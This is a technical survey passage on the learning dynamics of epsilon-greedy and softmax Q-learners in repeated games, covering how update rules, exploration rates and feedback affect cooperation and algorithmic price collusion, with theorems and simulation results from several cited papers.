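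At the tied state for g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the implied payoff is 3.509. While D is greedy for both players, cooperating yields only 1.89, and the resulting distortion of −1.457 far outweighs defection's true advantage of 0.19. Alice mostly lowers her estimate for the action she is playing, so defection's estimate falls relative to cooperation's even though defection is the better choice. While C is greedy, cooperating yields 3.51 and the distortion nearly disappears, but Alice tries D so rarely that its true advantage contributes only 0.01.

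If p(D) and p(C) were equal, the distortion would be zero and Δ would always rise at a tie. Setting ε = 1 would make them equal, but Alice would then choose at random in every round.

### Updating both actions in every round

Synchronous updating revises every Q-value in every round, so the update rates are equal and the agent is still free to play its greedy action. For an action it did not play, the agent uses the counterfactual payoff, which is what that action would have earned against the opponent's actual move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice needs only the payoff table to work this out, because she can infer Bob's move from her own payoff.

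Her fluid equations become

dQ(a)/dt = α [ r̄(a) + γ · max Q − Q(a) ]

for both actions. Subtracting one from the other removes the future term. It also removes Bob, because his cooperation adds g to the payoff of either action. What remains is

dΔ/dt = α(2 − g − Δ),

with the solution Δ(t) = (2 − g) + [Δ(0) − (2 − g)]e^(−αt). The gap tends to 2 − g whatever Bob does, even if he never settles down. Exploration plays no part in this. With α = 0.05 and starting values of 35.1 for C and 30 for D, defection takes the lead after about 66 rounds. With asynchronous updating, which changes only the played action's Q-value, it took about 1,310 rounds even with Bob's greedy action fixed. The same relation holds for the random learner in discrete rounds.

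Correct comparisons leave the players worse off. Two synchronous learners eventually earn 2.08 each per round, compared with 3.51 at the tied state. One synchronous learner is enough to cause this. If only Alice updates synchronously, D becomes her permanent greedy action, and Bob learns to defect too.

### Theorems for other learners and games

Banchio and Mantegazza extend the argument to a class of algorithms that they call separable reinforcers. Such an algorithm keeps one estimate per action, and its fluid equation has the form

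dQ(a)/dt = α_a [ U(Q(a), r̄(a)) + V(Q) ].

The function U rises with an action's expected payoff and falls with its current estimate, while V is the same for every action. In Q-learning, U is r̄(a) − Q(a) and V is γ · max Q.

Their Theorem 2 shows that unequal update rates can produce a tie between cooperation and defection in any Prisoner's Dilemma. It assumes that both players use the same greedy reinforcer, start with equal estimates, and have update rates that stay constant as long as the greedy action does not change. An open set of rates then allows a pseudo-steady state at the tie, so small changes to the rates do not destroy it. The proof uses a topological argument to find a point where the velocities on the two sides of the tie cancel, then makes cooperation's greedy share small enough that the path slides there. The theorem therefore shows that players can learn a dominated action,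 but not that they will play it often.

Simulations suggest that the problem also arises with more than two actions. Banchio and Mantegazza let two advertisers choose which of three keywords to bid on. Each advertiser has eight actions, and bidding on all three keywords is dominant. In 18 of 50 runs, each advertiser learned to avoid the keyword most valuable to the other, which doubled their expected payoffs from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

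Theorem 3 shows that equal relative learning rates solve this problem in any game where every player has a dominant strategy. A separable reinforcer with such rates learns its dominant strategy, and if its forward limit set is a single point, it also converges on that strategy. The opponents may use any algorithms, provided that from some time on every combination of their actions keeps at least some fixed positive probability, a condition Banchio and Mantegazza call full-support learning. The theorem needs this condition only when the dominant action is sometimes no better than another.

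The proof compares the dominant action D with any other action C. Since the rates are equal and V is common to both, only U can change their ranking. If the estimates are tied, D's higher payoff makes its estimate rise faster, so C cannot overtake it. If C is ahead, D's higher payoff and lower estimate both raise its U. The gap then shrinks at no less than some fixed positive speed, so it closes in finite time.

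Most pricing games have no dominant strategy. Theorem 4 covers games in which all players are epsilon-greedy reinforcers with equal rates, and ε is small enough that the opponents' exploration never reverses the ranking of two actions' payoffs. Every action the players learn then survives some order of repeatedly deleting actions that are strictly dominated by another single action. The proof applies the previous argument in stages. Once a dominated action has permanently fallen behind, the player plays it only when exploring. The other players then in effect face a smaller game, in which more actions may be dominated.

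If this process leaves one action for each player, equal rates lead to the Nash equilibrium. If it deletes nothing, the theorem rules out no actions. The theorem also does not guarantee that agents learn any action, since their rankings of the surviving actions may keep changing.

### Evidence from pricing simulations

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, tested the effect of the update rule. Two firms, each with a unit cost of 2, chose among 100 equally spaced prices between 0.01 and 10. The firm with the lower price sold one unit, and firms charging the same price split the sale. A monopolist would charge 10, while there are two Nash equilibria, one with both firms charging 2.03 and one with both charging 2.13. The algorithms had no memory, gave no weight to future profits, and used a learning rate of 0.1.

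The firms always charged the price with the highest estimate. Instead of exploring at random, they tried many prices because they started with optimistic estimates, between 10 and 20, when the highest possible profit was 8. The prices at the end of 100 runs were:

| Updating | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asynchronous | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Synchronous, using only downward-sloping demand | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |
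| Synchronous, with exact counterfactual profits | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The exact synchronous learners settled after about 105 rounds, whereas some asynchronous runs took 4,600. The intermediate version used only the rule that a firm cannot sell more by raising its price or less by lowering it. After each sale, it corrected any estimate that conflicted with this rule. This removed most of the excess, although the firm never saw its rival's price.

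In one asynchronous run, both firms stopped at a price of 8.89, where each earned about 3.4. A firm that undercut by one step would have earned 6.8, but each firm's estimate for the lower price was stuck below 3.4. Unlike in the coupling cycle in the Prisoner's Dilemma, nothing ever corrects the estimate, because there is no random exploration.

In their longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) therefore added random exploration for 10,000 rounds and then let the asynchronous algorithms settle. With exploration falling as 1/k in round k, the median final price was 8.03. In the version with the most exploration, the firms still picked at random in 40 per cent of rounds at the end of the exploration period, and had tried every price at least 48 times. The median was 4.15, still about twice the competitive price. Adding firms lowered prices more.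 Without random exploration, the median was 2.84 with three firms, and with ten firms almost no run ended above the competitive level.

Banchio and Mantegazza derive the competitive result for synchronous learners from Theorem 4, but this step appears to have a gap. Deleting strictly dominated prices removes only the prices below cost. A price of 9, for example, is not deleted, because no single price earns more than it does against every remaining price. If the rival charges 2.03, charging 9 earns nothing, and only charging 2.03 earns more. But if the rival charges 9, charging 2.03 earns far less than charging 9.

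Asker and colleagues give a different proof, for synchronous learners with no future term and no exploration. If both firms' prices stay fixed, each estimate approaches the profit its price would earn against the rival's fixed price. A firm whose price is not a best reply will therefore eventually leave it, so any resting point must be a Nash equilibrium. The firms reached a resting point in all 100 runs, though the proof does not show that they must.

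Persistent exploration would change this game, which shows why Theorem 4 requires a small ε. Suppose a rival's greedy price is 2.13 and it explores uniformly with ε = 0.1. With the paper's cost and demand figures, matching the rival earns about 0.07 per round. Charging about 6 and waiting for the rival to try a higher price earns 0.16. Matching earns more only if ε is below about 0.04.

Exact counterfactuals also do less to bring prices down to the competitive level when algorithms value the future and remember past prices. With 25 possible prices, γ = 0.95 and a memory of the last round, the median price was 6.25 for synchronous learners and 10 for asynchronous ones, while the highest competitive price was 2.52. A synchronous learner's update includes what it would have earned this round at another price, but not how its rival would have reacted next round, so the future part of the target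 can stay wrong.

### Feedback in auctions

Calculating counterfactual payoffs requires information that a bidder or seller may not have but an auction platform can provide. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), by Banchio and Skrzypacz, reports 500 simulations of a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Synchronous updating, which uses counterfactual payoffs to update the value of every action each round, restored competition. The bidders stayed at 0.9 only because the grid of allowed bids was coarse.

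Banchio and Mantegazza prove that in auctions and similar mechanisms where honest reporting is a dominant strategy, the platform need not publish everyone's bids. The least revealing feedback that suffices is a menu of the outcomes the bidder could have obtained with other reports. If there is one item for sale, this menu amounts to the minimum bid that would have won, which Google already discloses after its display advertising auctions.

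However, a platform may prefer to withhold such data. *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, by Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, simulates a generalised second-price auction, in which the highest bidders win advertising slots and each pays the next-highest bid per click. Three advertisers, who value a click at 3, 2 and 1, compete for two slots, one with five clicks and the other with two. This auction has many Nash equilibria, and the platform earns 10 under the usual competitive benchmark.

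When the advertisers saw all past bids and used synchronous updating with memory, revenue averaged 7.20. When they saw only their own rewards and used asynchronous updating without memory, it was 8.76, or 22 per cent higher. More information had made the bidding less competitive, the opposite of the result in the pricing game. But these two designs differ in memory as well as in the update rule, and further runs help to separate the two:

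| Updating | Memory | γ | Average revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronous | All last bids | 0.95 | 7.20 |
| Synchronous | All last bids | 0 | 8.57 |
| Synchronous | None | 0.95 | 8.65 |
| Asynchronous | Own last price | 0.95 | 7.87 |
| Asynchronous | None | 0.95 | 8.76 |

Without memory, the update rule made almost no difference. Synchronous updating lowered revenue substantially only when the learners also had memory and put positive weight on the future. Decarolis and colleagues did not test asynchronous learners that remembered all bids, so we cannot tell how much of the drop is due to synchronous updating itself. Their results do show that synchronous updating need not lead to the competitive benchmark when an auction has several equilibria, which is consistent with the limits of Theorem 4.

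### Equal rates without counterfactual payoffs

An agent that sees only its own payoffs can still equalise its expected update rates by dividing each action's step size by the probability of playing that action, so that rarer actions get larger steps. Banchio and Mantegazza apply this correction, known as inverse probability weighting, to a simple average of payoffs. On the fluid path it works as well as synchronous updating, and Theorem 3 applies.

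The correction can make individual steps large. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the non-greedy action is played with probability x = 0.05, so the corrected step α/x is 1 and each new payoff replaces the old estimate. With a smaller ε, the step would exceed 1 and overshoot the target.

Frequency-adjusted Q-learning limits the step. As Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) explain in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, the method grew out of a mismatch between theory and practice. An earlier deterministic model of Q-learning had implicitly assumed that agents update all actions in every round. Kaisers and Tuyls noticed the discrepancy in 2010 and changed the algorithm to fit the model, since they considered its behaviour more stable. Their rule for the action just played is

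Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · min(β/x, 1) · [ r + γ · max Q − Q(a) ],

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. Because of the cap, the step never exceeds α. But the rates are equal only if β is no larger than the probability of the rarest action, which is ε/n with n actions. All actions then learn at the expected speed αβ. At best, this is the speed at which an ordinary Q-learner updates its rarest action, so the method equalises the rates by slowing down the greedy action.

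Repeated-update Q-learning instead applies the ordinary update 1/x times to the same payoff. With the target held fixed, the combined step is

1 − (1 − α)^(1/x).

This is always below 1. When α is much smaller than x, it is close to α/x and the rates are nearly equal, but for larger α the rare action's value is still updated more slowly.

The table compares these rules for α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and two actions. The last column gives the standard deviation of Q(D) in the Prisoner's Dilemma with g = 1.8 and no future term, while cooperation remains the greedy action for both players. The true advantage of defection is 0.2.

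| Rule | Gap closed per round, greedy action | Gap closed per round, non-greedy action | Noise in Q(D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0.06 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 5% | 5% | 0.39 |
| Repeated updates | 5% | 3.2% | 0.27 |
| Frequency-adjusted, β = 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.06 |
| Frequency-adjusted, β = 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.06 |
| Synchronous | 5% | 5% | 0.06 |

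Agents that use inverse probability weighting or repeated updates learn quickly about defection, but the noise is larger than the advantage they have to detect. Frequency adjustment with β = 0.05 keeps the noise low, but agents then learn slowly about both actions.

Synchronous updating avoids this trade-off because each round provides a payoff for every action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the remaining noise doesn't affect the ranking of Alice's actions, since an accidental defection by Bob lowers both of her Q-values by the same amount.

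## Other two-action games and learners that differ

The cooperative tie in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the particular game and on the two learners being identical, with equal starting Q-values. Without these assumptions, the fluid path must include all four Q-values, two for each player.

Gomes and Kowalczyk proposed such a model in 2009 for learners without a future term. In it, each Q-value moves at a speed proportional to how often the agent plays the corresponding action. Against a learning opponent, these speeds can change where the Q-values end up, because they determine when Q-values cross, and every crossing changes the other player's payoffs.

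Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper tests a game in which one player does better if the two actions match and the other does better if they differ. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the model predicted continuing cycles, but the median Q-values over 5,000 simulated runs levelled off. Individual runs did cycle as predicted, but they were at different points of the cycle at any given time, so the median hid the movement. A flat average over many runs is therefore poor evidence that any single learner has settled.

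### Six classes of games

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, classified all two-player, two-action games. They added a term for future rewards and let the learning steps become infinitely small. They say that learners converge if the proportions in which they play their actions over short periods settle down. They generally assume that Q-values start at the highest level the payoffs allow.

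They first divide games by their equilibria, and then by whether some outcome gives both players a higher payoff than the equilibrium does. If a game has several equilibria, they compare the outcome with the lowest equilibrium payoffs.

| Subclass | Example | Equilibria | Better outcome for both? | Long-run behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | Matching Pennies | One mixed | No | Converges to the mixed equilibrium |
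| 1b | Spoiled Child | One mixed | Yes | Never settles |
| 2a | Bach or Stravinsky | Two pure, one mixed | No | Converges to a pure equilibrium |
| 2b | Chicken | Two pure, one mixed | Yes | Pure equilibrium or endless cycles, depending on the start |
| 3a | Deadlock | One pure | No | Converges to the pure equilibrium |
| 3b | Prisoner's Dilemma | One pure | Yes | Pure equilibrium or chaos, depending on the start |

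In Spoiled Child, a parent chooses between spoiling and punishing, and a child between behaving and misbehaving. The mixed equilibrium pays the parent 0.67 and the child 1.5, but spoiling a well-behaved child pays the parent 1 and the child 2. When both players favour these actions, their estimates rise above the equilibrium level. The child then finds through exploration that misbehaving pays 3, and starts to misbehave. The parent now does better by punishing, the estimates fall, and eventually the players return to spoiling and behaving. Wunder and colleagues report average payoffs of about 2 and 1.2 for this game, but these cannot be right for the payoffs they print, because if the parent averages 1.2, the child can average at most 1.6.

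The better outcome matters because of the same outdated estimates that sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After both players abandon such an outcome, their estimates for its actions stay high while play near the equilibrium lowers their other estimates, so both eventually return to it. If no outcome is better for both, at least one player has no inflated estimate to return to. A learner that gradually shifts its probabilities towards the better action avoids this problem. In simulations by Wunder and colleagues, gradient-based learners reached the equilibrium in both Spoiled Child and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

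The condition makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with g = 1.8, greedy cooperation by both players has a higher payoff than greedy defection by both whenever ε is below 0.89, but from equal starting values the tie disappears at ε = 0.67. Two thresholds in the paper also match results for equal starting values. For g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, they are 21.01 and 34.99, the points that divided the switching line into three parts.

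All six convergence results have only proof sketches, so they are less secure than Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem for equal starts. The sketch for Matching Pennies, for example, contains the claim that exploration brings each cycle a little closer to the equilibrium, but no calculation of how much closer. A calculation that is not in the paper supports this claim for learners without a future term. Near the equilibrium, the cycles shrink by a fraction αε/2 per round, the rate at which an agent learns the value of its non-greedy action. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, they shrink to 37 per cent of their size in about 400 rounds.

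The two definitions of a learned action also give different results in Matching Pennies. The path approaches a single point where each player's Q-values are tied, so each player learns both actions under the limit-set definition. But the rankings keep reversing along the path, faster and faster as the cycles shrink, so neither player learns either action under the late-times definition.

### Unequal starting values

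For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Wunder and colleagues used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The other player's cooperation is then worth three times what one's own cooperation costs, which corresponds to g = 1.5. At their exploration rate of 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.42 for this game, the path from their unequal starting values went through four phases:

1. Both players favour cooperation, until exploration makes defection look better to Alice.
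2. Alice defects while Bob still cooperates, and both of Bob's Q-values fall until they are tied.
3. Both players are now close to a tie. Play alternates between mutual cooperation and defection by one player, and Bob's estimates keep falling.
4. Bob's estimates become so low that defecting looks better to him whatever Alice does. He defects persistently, and Alice's estimates fall in turn.

After the fourth phase, both players usually return to cooperation and the sequence starts again, though it never repeats exactly. If that phase lasts long enough, they can instead end up defecting permanently. Low starting values also lead to permanent defection.

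In this example the two players earned about 2.75 and 2.45 on average. By the formulas for equal starts, each would earn 2.85 at the tie and 1.10 at the defection state. The players therefore kept most of the gain from cooperation despite their unequal starts. As ε falls, the phases of mutual cooperation lengthen in proportion to 1/ε. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* has a similar result for equal starts, where cooperation's greedy share tends to 1 as ε goes to zero.

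In an appendix, Banchio and Mantegazza followed two paths of the same four-dimensional system from almost identical starting values. The distance between the paths grew by 20 orders of magnitude and stopped growing only because the Q-values are bounded. Such sensitivity to tiny differences is the usual sign of chaos, and it means that nobody can predict when a particular learner will switch, even though the equations contain no randomness.

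The equations are also harder to define here because each player has a switching surface, and the two surfaces intersect where both players are tied. Four velocities meet there, one for each pair of greedy actions, and Filippov's method no longer determines a unique motion. Banchio and Mantegazza weight each pair by the product of the two players' greedy shares. This rule gives a unique motion wherever all four velocities push the path towards the double tie.

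With g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and no future term, this requires each player's tied Q-values to be above 3.72. No action's average payoff exceeds 3.71, so the estimates must fall until the path leaves this region. More generally, the path cannot rest there because a resting tie requires the players' greedy actions to be correlated, and multiplying the shares treats those actions as independent.

Numerical choices may affect the results near a double tie. Wunder and colleagues warn that how a simulation implements the continuous updates can change the long-run outcome, even as the step size approaches zero. Both papers base their case for chaos on simulations.

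Chaos changes what the agents learn. If the path keeps moving a fixed distance to either side of the tie, the forward limit set contains points where C is strictly higher and points where D is strictly higher, so the player learns neither action by either definition. With exactly equal starts, the player learns both.

Yet the difference in behaviour is much smaller than this suggests. In Banchio and Mantegazza's chaotic example, the path spent over 90 per cent of its time in a small square around the double tie, where each player's two Q-values were within about 0.1 of each other. The formal definition depends on whether the path ever leaves one side permanently, however brief its visits to the other side.

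### Learners with different exploration rates

Equal starting Q-values do not help if the algorithms differ, because the Q-values will separate anyway. Conjeaud (2023), in *Spontaneous coupling of Q-learning algorithms in equilibrium*, studied whether competition between two designers would eliminate the coupling. Each designer chooses an exploration rate, leaves their algorithm to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and receives its long-run average payoff.

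Conjeaud could not define coupling as a rest point on a switching surface, because of the problem at the double tie. He says instead that a pair of exploration rates allows coupling if the learners can avoid ending up at mutual defection from at least some starting values. He assumes that the long-run averages exist, and proves results for three extreme cases:

- If either learner always explores (ε = 1), there is no coupling. The other learner faces a stationary opponent and learns to defect.
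- If Alice never explores but Bob does, there is no coupling either. A long enough run of defections by Bob pushes Alice's Q-value for C below 2/(1 − γ), the value of permanent mutual defection. Her Q-value for D cannot fall that far, so she never cooperates again. Such a run may be extremely rare, but it is certain to happen eventually.
- If neither explores, both end up cooperating forever or defecting forever, depending on the starting values.

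For the third case, Conjeaud draws each starting Q-value at random from the range of values its action can have in the long run. The chance of permanent cooperation is then at least 4(1 − 1/g)⁴, or about 16 per cent at g = 1.8.

Zero exploration by both designers is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If Alice's designer switches to a positive rate, the learners end up defecting, and Alice's exploratory cooperation brings her average payoff below 2. If neither learner explores, her expected payoff is above 2 because they may cooperate permanently.

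Conjeaud also proves that every equilibrium allows coupling. If an equilibrium did not, and Bob's rate were positive, exploration would only lower Alice's payoff, so her designer would choose a rate of zero. But the best reply to zero is zero, so Bob's rate could not be positive. If both rates are zero, permanent cooperation is possible, so the equilibrium does allow coupling.

At zero exploration, however, the learners keep cooperating because they never try anything else. They do not go through the cycle of joint switching that earlier sections called coupling. The equilibrium result therefore shows that cooperation can survive competition between designers, but it does not show that coupling survives.

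Conjeaud addressed this more directly with simulations that varied g and both exploration rates over a grid of 8,000 combinations, with 50 to 100 runs for each. The learners spent the most time in mutual cooperation when their rates were low and equal. When the rates differed, the learner that explored more was usually the first to learn the advantage of defecting, and it exploited the other learner until that one caught up. Each designer therefore has a reason to make their learner explore slightly more than the rival's, but not much more, because that destroys the cooperation both benefit from.

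The simulated equilibria were nearly all symmetric. At low g, the only equilibrium was zero exploration. At intermediate g, there were also equilibria with positive exploration rates and a good deal of cooperation, and at high g the rates were lower again. Where cooperation was possible, the equilibrium rates were typically higher than the rates best for the two designers jointly, so competition between them weakened collusion but did not end it.

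The estimated payoffs were noisy, and no simulation lasted longer than 100,000 rounds. The second extreme case depends on rare streaks of defections, which may need more time to appear, so the simulations cannot confirm what happens over unlimited time when one learner hardly explores.

### Softmax exploration

Under Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, an agent plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is the temperature. The velocities therefore do not jump where two Q-values cross, so the path cannot slide. It can rest only where every Q-value equals its own target, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the Q-value of D is then strictly higher than that of C.

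Goll and colleagues built a deterministic model of such learners, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and T = 1. At its only rest point, both players cooperate with probability 0.227. D's Q-value there is 1.227 higher than C's, which is the true advantage of defecting against such an opponent. Each agent therefore learns only D, although it still cooperates in more than a fifth of rounds.

Earlier models, which assumed equal update rates, predicted that learners would reach this point within a few hundred steps, whatever γ was. Goll and colleagues weighted each action's update by the probability of playing it, as Gomes and Kowalczyk had done for epsilon-greedy learners. This did not move the rest point, but it made the point's stability depend on γ. When γ is below about 0.75, the point attracts all paths. Just above that value, any difference between the players' initial policies leads to a permanent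 cycle around the point. Above about 0.95, the point becomes a saddle, which attracts paths along some directions and repels them along others.

On such a cycle, the agent still learns D as long as its probability of cooperating never rises above one half, because the ranking of the Q-values changes at that point. Under softmax, a policy can therefore keep changing while the learned action stays the same.

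Softmax learners can also cooperate for a very long time without being at a rest point. In one simulated run with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.8, the players initially cooperated with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They appeared to settle on mutual cooperation, but abandoned it after about two million steps. In the deterministic model, two players who started at 0.9 took even longer to reach the rest point. The paper gives 40 million steps in one place and four billion in another.

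The delay occurs because softmax can make exploration very rare. At T = 1, an agent whose estimate for cooperation is 12 higher than its estimate for defection defects only about once in 160,000 rounds, so it almost never updates the latter. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 would still defect about once in 20 rounds. Goll and colleagues conclude that the cooperation they observed was a long transitional phase. This conclusion doesn't apply to the epsilon-greedy tie, which is a true rest point of the fluid equations when the learners start out equal.

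Chaos can still occur without the jumps. Geng, Barfuss and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games*, studied learners that store their policy separately from their value estimates and adjust it gradually. In a two-state version of Matching Pennies, the smooth equations produced regular cycles at low γ and chaos at high γ. A bonus for keeping the policy random suppressed the chaos and made the players converge.

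In this model the value estimates adjust much faster than the policy, so they are always accurate for the opponent's current behaviour, and the learner never relies on outdated estimates of a rarely tried action. Geng and colleagues prove that, without the bonus, a pure outcome is stable exactly when each player's action has a strictly higher value than the alternatives, given what the others do. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that a smooth policy model and epsilon-greedy Q-learning share the same stability condition for pure outcomes. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection meets this condition.

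## Whether the deterministic limit survives random exploration in the long run

The cooperative tie, its greedy share and the chaotic paths are properties of a differential equation. Theorem 1 of Banchio and Mantegazza links random learners to that equation only up to some finite time, so we need a further argument to apply the equation's forward limit set to learners that never stop exploring.

### Two limits that need not commute

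The theorem applies over a fixed length of time as α goes to zero. For a long-run claim about random learners, we first let time go to infinity at a given α, then let α go to zero.

An invented example shows how different the two answers can be. Suppose two learners alternate between spells of mutual cooperation, which last e^(0.5/α) rounds on average, and spells of mutual defection, which last e^(0.6/α) rounds on average. Spell lengths typically grow exponentially like this when small random steps have to push a system away from a stable point.

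| α | Average cooperative spell | Average defecting spell | Long-run share of cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 22,000 rounds | 163,000 rounds | 12% |
| 0.025 | 485 million rounds | 26 billion rounds | 1.8% |

If the learners start out cooperating at α = 0.025, they have about a 0.02 per cent chance of stopping within 100,000 rounds. A smaller α therefore makes cooperation look more permanent in any run of fixed length, but over unlimited time it makes cooperation disappear. Lengthening the runs only in proportion to 1/α, which keeps fluid time fixed, does not solve the problem.

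Some general results cover the case where time goes to infinity before the steps shrink. They concern the stationary distribution of a random process, which gives the long-run fraction of time it spends in each state. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) reports a theorem by Roth and Sandholm that, under suitable conditions, this distribution concentrates on the Birkhoff centre of the matching differential inclusion as the steps shrink. The Birkhoff centre consists of the points that some solution keeps returning to, together with the limits of those points.

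If all paths lead to the same rest point, the centre is just that point and the order of the limits does not matter. *Constant Step Stochastic Approximations Involving Differential Inclusions* (2016) uses this argument for an algorithm whose paths all converge to zero. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, when exploration is below the threshold, the centre includes both the defection state and the tie, and the theorem does not determine how learners divide their time between them.

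### Fixing the learning rate and shrinking exploration

Xu and Zhao take a different limit, in which they keep α fixed, let time run to infinity, and then let ε go to zero. They restrict the Q-values to a grid, because computers store numbers with finite precision, so the two learners together form a Markov chain with finitely many states.

The results cover games in which two players choose from the same ranked list of actions, such as prices. When both choose the same action, their payoffs are higher the higher that action is. When they choose different actions, the player with the higher one gets a fixed low payoff. If both choose the same action above the lowest, either player could get a higher payoff by switching alone to some lower action. A player's payoff never falls when the opponent switches to a higher action. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose the lowest action.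 The Prisoner's Dilemma with parameter g fits this description, with defection as the lowest action.

Without exploration, learners can get stuck at any pair of identical actions, and by Proposition 1 they always end up at one, whatever their starting values. A pair of different actions cannot last, because the losing player's estimate falls until the lowest action looks better. The players also cannot alternate forever between two pairs of identical actions, because each estimate would have to return to the same value at every switch, but the two pairs have different payoffs and move the estimates toward different levels.

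Xu and Zhao call these final states absorbing. With g = 1.8 and γ = 0.9, mutual cooperation is absorbing if each player's Q(C) is 36 and each Q(D) is below 36.

Exploration lets the chain leave every state, so it has a single stationary distribution. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the chain spends there stays positive as ε goes to zero. According to Theorem 1, only one state is stochastically stable. In this "Nash state", both players choose the lowest action and correctly estimate the value of every other action, given what the opponent does. In the example, Q(D) is 20 and Q(C) is 19.8 for both Alice and Bob. Cooperation can last forever if nobody explores, but if both players keep exploring, its share of the time goes to zero as ε does.

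### Counting deviations

The proof is based on counting deviations, meaning choices of a non-greedy action. With two actions and a small ε, one of the players deviates about once every 1/ε rounds, and both deviate in the same round about once every 4/ε² rounds. From any other absorbing state, a series of single deviations leads to the Nash state, with time for play to settle after each one. Leaving the Nash state takes at least two deviations close together. As ε approaches zero, the wait for two such deviations grows without bound relative to the wait for one.

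A single deviation has no lasting effect at the Nash state in the example. If Bob tries C, he gets 1.8, and his target is 1.8 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.8, which equals his current estimate for C. Alice's Q(D) rises briefly and then returns to 20. At α = 0.05, even one round in which both try C does not make either agent prefer C, because it raises each Q(C) only to 19.89, still below Q(D) = 20.

The players' exit from cooperation is harder to follow because they often return to it. This round-by-round calculation, which is not in the paper, uses g = 1.8, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05. Both players are cooperating, and each has Q(C) = 36. Alice's Q(D) is 30, and Bob's is 35.995.

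1. Bob tries D once. His Q(D) rises to 36.005, so he goes on defecting.
2. Alice keeps cooperating and gets 1.8 per round. After 81 rounds, counting Bob's first try, her Q(C) has fallen below 30 and she switches to D.
3. For the next 16 rounds Bob defects while Alice goes back and forth between C and D. Both of her Q-values fall. Bob's Q(D) falls too, because Alice now defects in more than half of the rounds.
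4. Bob's Q(D) drops to 35.986, below his Q(C), and he returns to cooperation at a moment when Alice is cooperating too. Both players cooperate again, and Alice's Q(C) climbs back towards 36.

Play is back where it started, but Alice's Q(D) has fallen from 30 to 29.56 even though she never explored. Xu and Zhao show that this happens in general. A player takes up a greedy action when its estimate is the highest, and drops it only when that estimate has fallen below that of another action, whose estimate has not changed in the meantime. The action's estimate is therefore lower when the player drops it than when the player took it up.

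The proof constructs a path that repeats such episodes, with only Bob exploring. Alice's estimates fall until cooperation looks worse to her than permanent mutual defection. She then defects for good, and Bob learns to do the same.

With many prices, undercutting can cycle instead of ending at the lowest price. The firm with the higher price sells nothing, so it eventually undercuts its rival, and the two take turns lowering their prices. But the Q-values of low prices are often too high. The firm that wins the market at a low price then earns less than its Q-value, so it abandons that price too. Both firms jump back to higher prices and start undercutting again. Prices can cycle while one player's Q-values for the lowest actions keep falling, so Xu and Zhao rank states first by these Q-values and only then by the actions the players choose.

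### Why convergence can be too slow to see

Theorem 1 contains no estimate of how long this takes. A chain of a million single deviations counts as easy, because each deviation takes only about 1/ε rounds. Xu and Zhao note that the standard measures of speed for such chains do not distinguish between values of α and γ.

The proof also relies on a sequence of rounds in which only one player explores. If Alice explores as well, she can undo the progress. When she tries D against a cooperating Bob after the episode above, her target is 36.2 and her Q(D) rises by 0.33, three quarters of the amount it had just fallen. Bob needs two tries to set off the next episode, and if Alice also makes two in that period, her Q(D) rises by 0.65 and ends up higher than it was before the previous episode.

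In pricing games the effect is stronger, because a firm also tries prices that are clearly unprofitable. Suppose two firms without costs both charge 1 and split sales of one unit, so each earns 0.5 per round. At γ = 0.8, their Q-value for that price is 2.5. A firm that tries a price of 0.1 sells the whole unit and earns 0.1, but its target is 0.1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.1. If it charged 0.1 forever and always sold the whole unit, the correct Q-value would be 0.5. The value of 2.1 is correct if the firm returns to 1 after one round at 0.1, but it is far too high once a price war has made that return impossible.

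Xu and Zhao compare the process to a random walk with the Nash state at its far end. Exploration moves the learners one step closer with probability p, one step back with probability q, and otherwise leaves them where they are. Let d_k be the expected number of explorations needed to advance from position k to k + 1. Then d_0 = 1/p, and

d_k = 1/p + (q/p) d_(k−1),

because a step back has to be made good before the walk can advance. Adding up these times for a walk of length L gives

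H = L/(p − q) + [ q/(p − q)² ] · [ (q/p)^L − 1 ]

if p and q differ, and L(L + 1)/(2p) if they are equal.

| Forward probability p | Backward probability q | Explorations at L = 20 | Explorations at L = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 180 | 380 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 840 | 3,280 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 99,500 | 332 million |

The time grows roughly in proportion to the length if forward steps are more likely, and exponentially with the length if backward steps are more likely.

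To estimate these quantities, Xu and Zhao simulated two firms with 100 possible prices between 0.1 and 1 and an exploration rate ε of 10⁻¹⁰. They made this feasible by using a formula to compute the long stretches between explorations instead of simulating each round. They measured time in units of 1/ε rounds, in which each firm explores once on average.

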